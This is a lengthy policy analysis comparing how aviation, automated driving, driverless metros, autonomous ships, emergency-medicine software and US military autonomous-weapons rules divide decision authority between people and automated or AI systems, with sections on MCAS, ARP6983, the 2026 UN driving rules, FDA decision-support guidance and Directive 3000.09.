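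Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent, and two copies of one program contain the same mistakes. Nobody can reliably predict software errors per flight hour, so aviation rules govern how developers write and check software instead. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

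The first step of this method, classifying a failure, requires an engineer to assume how the crew will respond. MCAS, a function on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it. On two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Neither crew regained control, and 346 people died.

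The redesigned function compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. The first change checks whether the data can be trusted, and the other two limit the machine's authority. The shared architecture would have required both kinds of safeguard from the start. The accidents are therefore evidence that a sector's own experience is not enough, even when its rules are unusually thorough.

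### Why learned functions fit badly

Aviation's method also assumes that people designed the software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains where that assumption fails for machine learning. In conventional software, engineers write requirements and can trace the source code back to them. A trained model's detailed design comes from data, and people can't readily understand it or trace it directly to the function's purpose.

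The usual software tests are also less informative for neural networks. The program that runs a network may be little more than a loop of multiplications, so a few inputs can execute every line of code while leaving nearly all of the model's behaviour untested.

Long trials cannot fill this gap at the highest level. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Demonstrating 10⁻⁵, the target for a major failure, would take 300,000 hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day could complete those hours in ten months, but the result would apply only to the conditions the fleet met.

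The coming standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324, adds a process called learning assurance. Developers set requirements for the model's performance and data quality. They treat the model and its data processing as one bounded component and fit it into the existing safety assessment. The 2025 draft applies only up to level C. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and requires that the model stop learning before it enters service. It leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to a later issue.

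The level C limit still allows learned functions in some critical tasks. ARP4754B lets independent components share the protection against a catastrophic failure, for example with one at level A and another no lower than level C. A learned function could in principle steer while a conventional monitor and backup, developed to level A, provide most of the assurance. Run-time assurance uses the same division of labour, and aviation's existing rules already accommodate this part of the shared architecture.

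The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The draft leaves out human factors, so it offers no guidance on when a pilot should take over from a learned function. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors.

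### What EASA and the FAA have proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship with the person using it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists four levels:

- **Level 0:** AI gathers or analyses information without dealing directly with the user or feeding into a decision.
- **Level 1:** AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
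- **Level 2:** AI cooperates or collaborates with a person and may decide or act automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA's March 2024 concept paper subdivides the upper levels by how much authority the person keeps. People keep full authority when they cooperate with an AI that carries out tasks they have set, but only partial authority when they collaborate with it more closely. A person can still override the AI at level 3A but not at level 3B.

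Having a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, so EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong, and how training, alerts and override support it. EASA doesn't want other aviation authorities to copy its model unchanged, and sees more value in common questions, terminology and expectations about evidence. Its hesitation to export the whole model even to other aviation regulators suggests that applying it to hospitals would be harder still.

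Binding rules are at an earlier stage than this guidance. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA intends them to apply first to the aviation areas that the Act singles out and later to others. It planned a second notice for 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation, but its September paper lists only the first notice. That paper also lists Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which came out on 3 June 2026 and is still guidance.

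In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA prefers to work through existing certification rules and industry standards, which makes the delay to ARP6983 more important, and to gain experience with lower-risk uses first. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and so needs continuing assurance. It also tells engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, because responsibility lies with designers and users, not with a tool. EASA, by contrast, writes about "human-AI teaming", so a shared architecture that lists the machine as a holder of authority would fit EASA's vocabulary better than the FAA's.

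### The UN rules on automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes separate votes on the same requirements under two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose parties accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Regulation No. 26 is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

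Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Under the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the parties on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, it would take 13 objections to stop it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter estimate of about a month for the rules to take effect.

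The automated driving rules cover systems that can perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations.

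A safety management system is the organisation and procedures a manufacturer uses to find and control risks throughout a vehicle's life. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority checks, among other things, who is responsible for safety and how the company involves its staff in a safety culture.

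The safety case must then show, through claims, arguments and evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might claim that its vehicle will stop for pedestrians at night, argue that it detects them from farther away than its stopping distance, and support that argument with measurements from a test track. The claim holds only within the operational design domain, so the manufacturer must also describe where the vehicle may drive, at what speeds, in what weather and light, and among what other traffic.

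The case must meet the standard of a "competent and careful human driver", which the rules do not define numerically. The draft guidance lets manufacturers compare their system with a model driver or with expected driving behaviour, or combine approaches, and does not presume that any approach is better. Two companies could therefore satisfy the same rule with different evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade body, objected that nobody can yet measure the benchmark objectively. It supported ratification but also said that systems could not meet the requirement that their driving "shall not cause collisions".

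The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible, and the Alliance complained that this requirement extends to the qualifications of individual staff. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which also summarises the group's working papers, describes a proposal that test users should reflect the people likely to use the system, not just engineers. This matters for authority because an engineer who knows what a warning means will probably respond faster than a first-time passenger. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants.

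Manufacturers must keep monitoring autonomous vehicles after they go on sale. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), they must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operational design domain. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and the rules are written on the assumption that its software does not learn while driving. It must also support remote termination and remain off until someone restores authorisation, so a party outside the vehicle can withdraw the machine's authority altogether.

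### Users, handover and fallback

The UN rules address authority most directly in their provisions on users. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish two kinds of driving feature. "ADSF-1" features rely on a fallback user, a person who must resume driving when the system prompts them, while "ADSF-2" features do not.

An ADSF-1 feature must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If the user is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from April, states that both types of feature should aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

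The readiness check depends partly on where the user has looked. The working papers define the area relevant to driving as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may need to have looked at only one of these zones or at several. This check is stronger than sounding a warning and assuming that somebody heard it. But a glance at a mirror does not prove that the user has understood the traffic behind, so the vehicle could still hand over control to someone with a negative time margin.

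People outside the vehicle may also hold authority. According to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, if police or other road-safety staff order a vehicle to pull over, an ADSF-1 feature could acceptably respond by transferring control to the fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a proposal that, if a vehicle has no fallback user, would let a suitable user or the road-safety officer drive it after a collision.

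Some important cases remain open. In May 2026 the drafting group listed remote assistance as a subject the original rules do not address, and switching off the driving system as one that needs improvement. It also dropped an explanation of how the fallback might differ between ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 features, because its experts had not fully explored the question. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that a manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it by stopping in an unsafe place.

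FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China will add more detailed technical requirements and strengthen user training. A common rule for one mode of transport thus still needs national requirements, including requirements for what the human has to know.

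### Engineering standards and national law

Carmakers also use engineering standards to build the evidence. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily people can control it. These ratings give an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest, whereas in aviation A is the strictest. A life-threatening fault in an everyday driving situation gets level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, but only level B if at least 99% could.

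The standard therefore gives credit for a capable driver, as Boeing's analysis of MCAS gave credit for a capable crew, but this credit cannot apply to a car with nobody at the wheel. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding "transferability" and "predictability" wherever the standard refers to controllability. The proposal would also explicitly protect road users outside the vehicle and require the fallback to finish in time to keep them safe. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains that a newer specification, ISO/TS 5083, extends ISO 26262's approach to vehicles in which the driver is no longer the fallback.

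ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, through performance limits or foreseeable misuse. For example, a camera may work exactly as its makers intended and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) relates the standard to the rare and unfamiliar situations that learned perception handles poorly. ISO 21448 is the closer match to the problem of data trust, since a sensor can pass its own fault checks while giving a misleading picture.

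The United States has no pre-approval system that these methods would easily fit into. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which must by law be objective. No federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires reports of certain crashes. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for incorporating a global regulation, and to give written notice if it decides it cannot. Sidley judged it almost certain that the United States would not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

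US states set many of the conditions for driverless vehicles. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Texas, United States*, Texas requires vehicles that need no human driver to carry a recording device and to be able to obey its traffic laws and reach a "minimum risk condition" if something goes wrong. Commercial operators also need state authorisation and must give the emergency services a guide to moving the vehicle and contacting a fleet specialist. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, is intended to replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

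Britain has a single statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to implement fully in the second half of 2027. It allows vehicles to be authorised as self-driving if they are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle may have a "user-in-charge", who must respond to a demand to take over, or it may travel without one under a licensed operator. The vehicle must give the user enough time to take control and must cope safely if the user does not. In the law reform report that preceded the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales also considered how to prevent dangerous interventions by the user-in-charge.

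The European Union has its own law for approving fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and lawyers expect the EU to adopt Regulation No. 185 as well.

### Driverless metros and autonomous ships

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s. Their signalling computers give each train a "movement authority", which is permission to travel up to a set point on the track. The computers also calculate the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time, and brake if it exceeds that speed. The most automated lines have no staff on board, and people in a control centre deal with exceptions such as a failed detector. European railway standards use a method similar to aviation's, setting a tolerable rate of dangerous failures between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for the most critical signalling functions. The fallback is usually to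 stop, which is safe because barriers keep almost everything else off the line, but if there is a fire in a tunnel, operators generally try to bring the train to the next station. Machines can hold routine authority on metros without a person on board because most of the hazards that a driver used to watch for have been removed, which is not possible on a city street.

Shipping regulators have kept a person formally in charge of autonomous ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, scheduled a voluntary code on autonomous cargo ships for May 2026, with a mandatory code to follow in 2032 after regulators have gained experience with the first. While drafting the code, IMO committees agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master may be ashore but must be able to intervene when necessary. Different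 people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, so the handover between them also affects safety. The drafts also use an "operational envelope", similar to a car's operational design domain, and fallback states for a ship that can no longer operate within it. Slowing down and waiting may work in open water, but in a narrow channel the ship could drift aground or block other traffic.

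### Who decides during operation

Each regime names somebody or something that may decide, but leaves part of the division of authority to designers, operators or later rules.

| Regime | Who decides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | The pilot in command has final authority | How far software may limit the pilot's commands |
| UN automated driving rules | The system, until a checked handover to a fallback user if there is one | The role of remote assistants |
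| Driverless metros | The signalling system, with control-centre staff handling exceptions | How much evidence staff need before they move a train that the system has stopped |
| Draft IMO code | A human master, on board or ashore, supervises the ship's systems | How quickly the master must be able to intervene |

Despite the pilot's formal authority, aviation has no single rule for who prevails when a pilot and a flight computer disagree. In normal operation, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners block commands that would exceed certain limits, for example on bank angle. Boeing's 777 resists such commands but can be overridden by a pilot who applies enough force. Regulators have certified both designs. Assurance levels do not settle the question, because they determine how carefully engineers must develop a function, not when its command should take effect. EASA's AI levels, like the older scales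 of automation, include no rule for moving from one level to another in flight.

On the road, the driver's authority over an automated system depends on which regulation applies. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, the driver always remains responsible for control (EUR-Lex). Regulation No. 157 lets an automated lane-keeping system drive, but the driver can override it at any time (Lexploria). Under the new rules, disabling the manual controls while the system drives can be a safeguard against misuse (Inside Global Tech). Motorists who change cars might therefore not realise that they can no longer override the system, unless the car makes this clear.

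The new road rules come closest to the shared architecture because they require a check on the person before authority is transferred and specify what happens if nobody responds. They do not require the vehicle to calculate a time margin for that person or to adjust its authority continuously according to how far its data can be trusted. The IMO's requirement for a means to intervene also does not account for the time needed to use it. A master ashore who watches several ships might have working controls for all of them but time to use only one set when two ships need help at once.

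## Existing rules in emergency medicine and military command

Regulators assess an airliner or a driverless car as a single product for which one manufacturer is responsible, but emergency medicine and military command have no equivalent product. A resuscitation team works with monitors, records and software from many suppliers, and an air-defence crew works with sensors, weapons and orders that change from one mission to the next. Regulators and defence ministries approve the components, but clinical practice and the chain of command mostly determine who may do what with them. Much of what a shared authority architecture would standardise is therefore outside any product approval.

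### Medical software that counts as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat patients. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recounts, Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

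1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

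The fourth condition concerns authority, because a user who can check a recommendation remains the real decision-maker. A doctor choosing a long-term drug for high blood pressure has time to check, but a nurse with a collapsing patient usually doesn't.

The FDA revised its reading of these conditions in January 2026, in the final guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The 2022 version had ruled out software for time-critical decisions under the third condition, and the new version drops most of that language. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that the FDA has retreated from treating time pressure and automation bias as reasons to regulate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues instead that the FDA's overall approach is unchanged. It says the FDA moved the limit to the fourth condition,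 reasoning that a professional may be unable to review a recommendation independently when time is critical. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* adds that several of the FDA's own examples still treat time-critical software as a device. Covington's reading is the safer one for a manufacturer to follow, because software that fails only the fourth condition can still be regulated as a device.

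Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. A time margin could serve as the test. Suppose a program reads an ambulance crew's notes and recommends a hospital, and the crew must choose within 4 minutes. A paramedic who needs 3 minutes to read the recommendation, check its basis and choose has a margin of +1 minute. A paramedic who is also treating the patient might need 5 minutes. The margin is then −1 minute, and the program in effect makes the decision.

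A patient in cardiac arrest may depend on several programs before a doctor arrives, and the American rules treat them differently.

| Stage | Software | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | Prompts the call handler to suspect a cardiac arrest | Device: the decision is time-critical, and many call handlers are not health professionals |
| Dispatch | Finds the nearest free ambulance | Probably not a device, since it neither diagnoses nor treats |
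| Ambulance | Interprets the heart trace | Device: it analyses a signal |
| Triage | Suggests an urgency level from the patient's notes | Depends on whether the nurse has time to check the basis |
| Resuscitation | Decides whether a defibrillator may give a shock | Device, in the strictest class |

The FDA may not regulate the dispatch program as a device, even though its errors can kill. Survival from cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent for every minute without resuscitation or a shock, so sending the second-nearest ambulance could do more harm than misreading a heart trace. In aviation, the severity of that outcome would determine how much evidence the developers had to produce. The FDA first considers a product's intended purpose, and considers risk only if the product counts as a device.

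The 2026 guidance is also more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. National Law Review notes that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Resuscitation protocols often prescribe a single next step, but this leniency would rarely help resuscitation software, which would count as a device anyway because of the time pressure.

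### Approval, updates and devices that adjust treatment

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. No rule sets a general maximum failure rate like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Manufacturers instead manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. They identify hazards, estimate and reduce each risk, judge the risk that remains, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale. To reduce a risk, they must try a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

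A common way of estimating the probability splits it in two:

probability of harm = probability of a hazardous situation × probability that the situation leads to harm

Suppose a bedside monitor misses a dangerous fall in blood oxygen once in 10,000 patient-days. In intensive care, with a nurse close by, perhaps 1 in 100 misses leads to serious harm, so the rate of serious harm is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per patient-day. On a short-staffed ward, 1 in 5 might, which raises the rate to 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. The same monitor is therefore 20 times as dangerous on the ward. The manufacturer has to assume some level of staffing, much as Boeing had to assume how a crew would respond to MCAS.

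Manufacturers of software that learns from data want to retrain it after approval. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change, sets out how it will retrain, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

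A plan might let the maker of a stroke detector retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. It probably could not let the detector go from advising a doctor to acting whenever the doctor doesn't object, because that would change the device's intended use. In the hypothetical example from *Human–AI Handovers*, an X-ray system gains authority after an audit of 500 cases. A manufacturer could build in such an increase only if the original approval covered the higher level of authority, so the FDA would have to evaluate that level before the audit meant to justify it.

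Some devices already adjust treatment without waiting for a clinician. An international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers these "physiologic closed-loop controllers", which measure something in the body and change the treatment to keep it near a target. For example, a ventilator may adjust the oxygen supply according to the patient's blood oxygen. If the finger clip that measures blood oxygen slips, the ventilator could supply more oxygen than the patient needs. The standard requires developers to analyse such disturbances and provide a fallback mode. A sensible fallback would be to return to a preset oxygen level and sound an alarm, since switching off the ventilator could kill the patient.

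This is the closest medical equivalent of run-time assurance, and it addresses data trust and fallback. It still depends on a clinician being near enough to respond to the alarm, which a product standard cannot ensure.

### The product in use

England has one standard for manufacturers of health IT systems, DCB0129, and another for the hospitals, ambulance services and other organisations that deploy them, DCB0160. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The manufacturer cannot know how many patients each nurse looks after or what staff do when the network fails, so the hospital has to analyse those risks itself.

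Suppose an ambulance service buys software that monitors emergency calls and flags likely cardiac arrests. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer would analyse how missed arrests and false alarms could harm patients. Under DCB0160, the ambulance service would have to consider what happens if a call handler dismisses a correct flag, if the caller's answers contradict it, or if the software stops working during a call.

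Accuracy alone is a poor guide to these risks. Researchers in Copenhagen tested software of this kind that had recognised more cardiac arrests than human dispatchers did on recorded calls. In a randomised trial published in 2021, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised about 93% of confirmed arrests, compared with about 91% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to DCB0160. The FDA regulates products and largely leaves the practice of medicine to clinicians, hospitals and the states. Accreditation bodies require hospitals to manage their alarms, but hospitals need not write a safety case for each new system they start using.

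DCB0160 therefore comes closer than the American rules to governing authority while a system is in use. But the hospital writes its safety case before the system goes live and revises it after significant changes. The standard does not require a system that checks, during a shift, whether the nurse who should respond is busy with somebody else.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, governs how the armed forces develop and approve them. The version on the Pentagon's website, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), dates from 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would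 limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement.

Under the 2023 text, a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, "appropriate" is a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgement for every weapon. A commander can exercise judgement before launch by choosing the weapon and where and when it is used, so the phrase doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It prefers "human judgment" to talk of a human "in the loop", which falsely implies continuous oversight that people lack even with existing conventional weapons.

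The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once somebody has activated it. It is "operator-supervised" if operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

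The US Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is.

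Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks are also exempt if they fire only at equipment such as incoming missiles. Time pressure therefore has opposite effects in the two sectors. The FDA regulates time-critical software because the user may be unable to check its advice. The Pentagon exempts time-critical missile defence from its highest level of review, though not from ordinary testing, because defenders could die waiting for a person's approval and the targets are not people. A shared architecture could measure the time margin in both settings, but it would need a different rule for each when the margin is negative.

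### Software that recommends targets

The directive applies only to weapons. CSIS argues that people still think of a drone or missile when they read the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, although the software that combines sensor reports and assigns targets increasingly makes the important choice. CSIS would extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes tightening the existing terms instead.

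CSIS's proposal would still leave out software that only recommends. Suppose a program lists 50 targets and an officer approves each in a few seconds. The weapon that strikes them counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the targets, so it needs no senior review, even though the officer may not have had time to check any of them. American medical law, by contrast, exempts decision-support software only if the user can review the basis for its recommendations. Directive 3000.09 requires data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit, but this requirement applies to weapon systems, and the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to consider a target.

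Military doctrine may also be moving away from approval of each action. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. People currently initiate actions, but the new text anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the revision only because the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine covers future systems.

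### Testing and accepting risk

Directive 3000.09 requires testing a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This fallback rule resembles Oktenli's proposal that a strike should abort when authorisation does not arrive.

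The directive also requires further testing, as the Pentagon's test director sees fit, for each new "operating state" added to a weapon. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. An armed force that added a shared authority layer to an existing weapon would add both states and transitions, so it could not rely on tests of the same layer in an ambulance or a car.

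Military safety also differs from civil safety in the risk of not acting. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Withholding a shock is usually the cautious choice for a defibrillator, but a ship's defences may let a missile through if they hold fire.

The directive cites MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, for system safety. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and the combination gives a high, serious, medium or low risk. A fault that could kill somebody is a high risk if it is likely to happen sometime in the life of an item, and a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible. A named official must then accept any remaining risk. The programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but a programme executive officer has to accept a serious one, and only the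 service's acquisition executive can accept a high one. Representatives of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

In civil aviation, regulators do not certify a design that misses the target for catastrophic failures. Under MIL-STD-882E, a sufficiently senior official may accept a comparable risk because the mission justifies it. A probability threshold that prevents approval in civil aviation would therefore only determine who may approve the risk if it were copied into the military standard.

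The standard also grades software by how much control it has over hazardous equipment. Software is "autonomous" if it could cause an accident before anyone or anything could detect the fault and intervene, and "semi-autonomous" if independent safety mechanisms would have time to do so. This grade and the severity of the possible accident determine how thoroughly developers must analyse and test the software. Military engineers therefore already consider something like a time margin, but they assess it during design and not for a particular operator on a particular day.

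Written policy can be stricter than practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the 10 projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The principles come from a memo and are not binding rules. The sample is too small to show how common these gaps are, but an authority layer would depend on this kind of monitoring.

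### British duty holders and legal review of weapons

America's allies use different wording in their policies. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations, all based on the same body of law. Britain's, set out in a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In November 2024 the ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Under JSP 936, teams must consider ethical and legal risks along with safety, and each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

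British forces combine this with a system of duty holders. A duty holder is a named person, often a senior officer, who is personally accountable for an activity that could endanger life. They must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they cannot, they must stop the activity or refer it to someone more senior. A hospital's clinical safety officer oversees the safety analysis but does not usually have the power to stop an activity.

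Lawyers also have to review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party, and although the United States is not, its own policy requires similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding. These reviews cover the weapon and its expected use. They cannot establish that a particular attack is proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target at the time.

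These reviews can also be quick. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 the defense secretary asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must use evidence from other services and federal agencies that have already cleared the system. This shows that evidence can transfer between organizations, but the transfer depends on matching systems, configurations and threats, which a hospital and a warship would not have.

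### Rules of engagement

Armed forces were using rules of engagement to allocate authority long before AI. These orders set out when, where, against whom and with how much force personnel may act. They can reserve some decisions, such as whether to carry out a strike likely to harm civilians, for a senior commander and leave others to the people on the spot. American forces always keep the right to defend themselves.

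In air defence, a commander can also set one of three weapons control orders.

| Order | When units may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order |
| Weapons tight | Only at aircraft identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | At any aircraft not identified as friendly |

These orders work much like authority states. A commander can change them by radio, everyone has trained on them, and they include a default for doubtful cases. Units may fire on an unidentified aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". The US Navy's "command by negation" is an arrangement between people that resembles a human on the loop. Subordinate commanders act on their own initiative and keep their superior informed, and the superior steps in only to stop them.

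Supporters of a shared architecture can fairly cite this as evidence that explicit states and rehearsed transitions work under pressure. Opponents can reply that it works because of rank, discipline and years of common training. A dispatcher, a paramedic and a surgeon belong to different organisations and have no common commander.

The rules are also written for human readers. A sailor deciding whether an approaching boat shows hostile intent considers its speed and course, but also the local fishing season and how the crew reacts to a warning. A machine needs measurable criteria, which somebody has to choose beforehand. Directive 3000.09 therefore places the duty to follow the rules of engagement on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon.

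### The Geneva talks

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although existing humanitarian law applies to them. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

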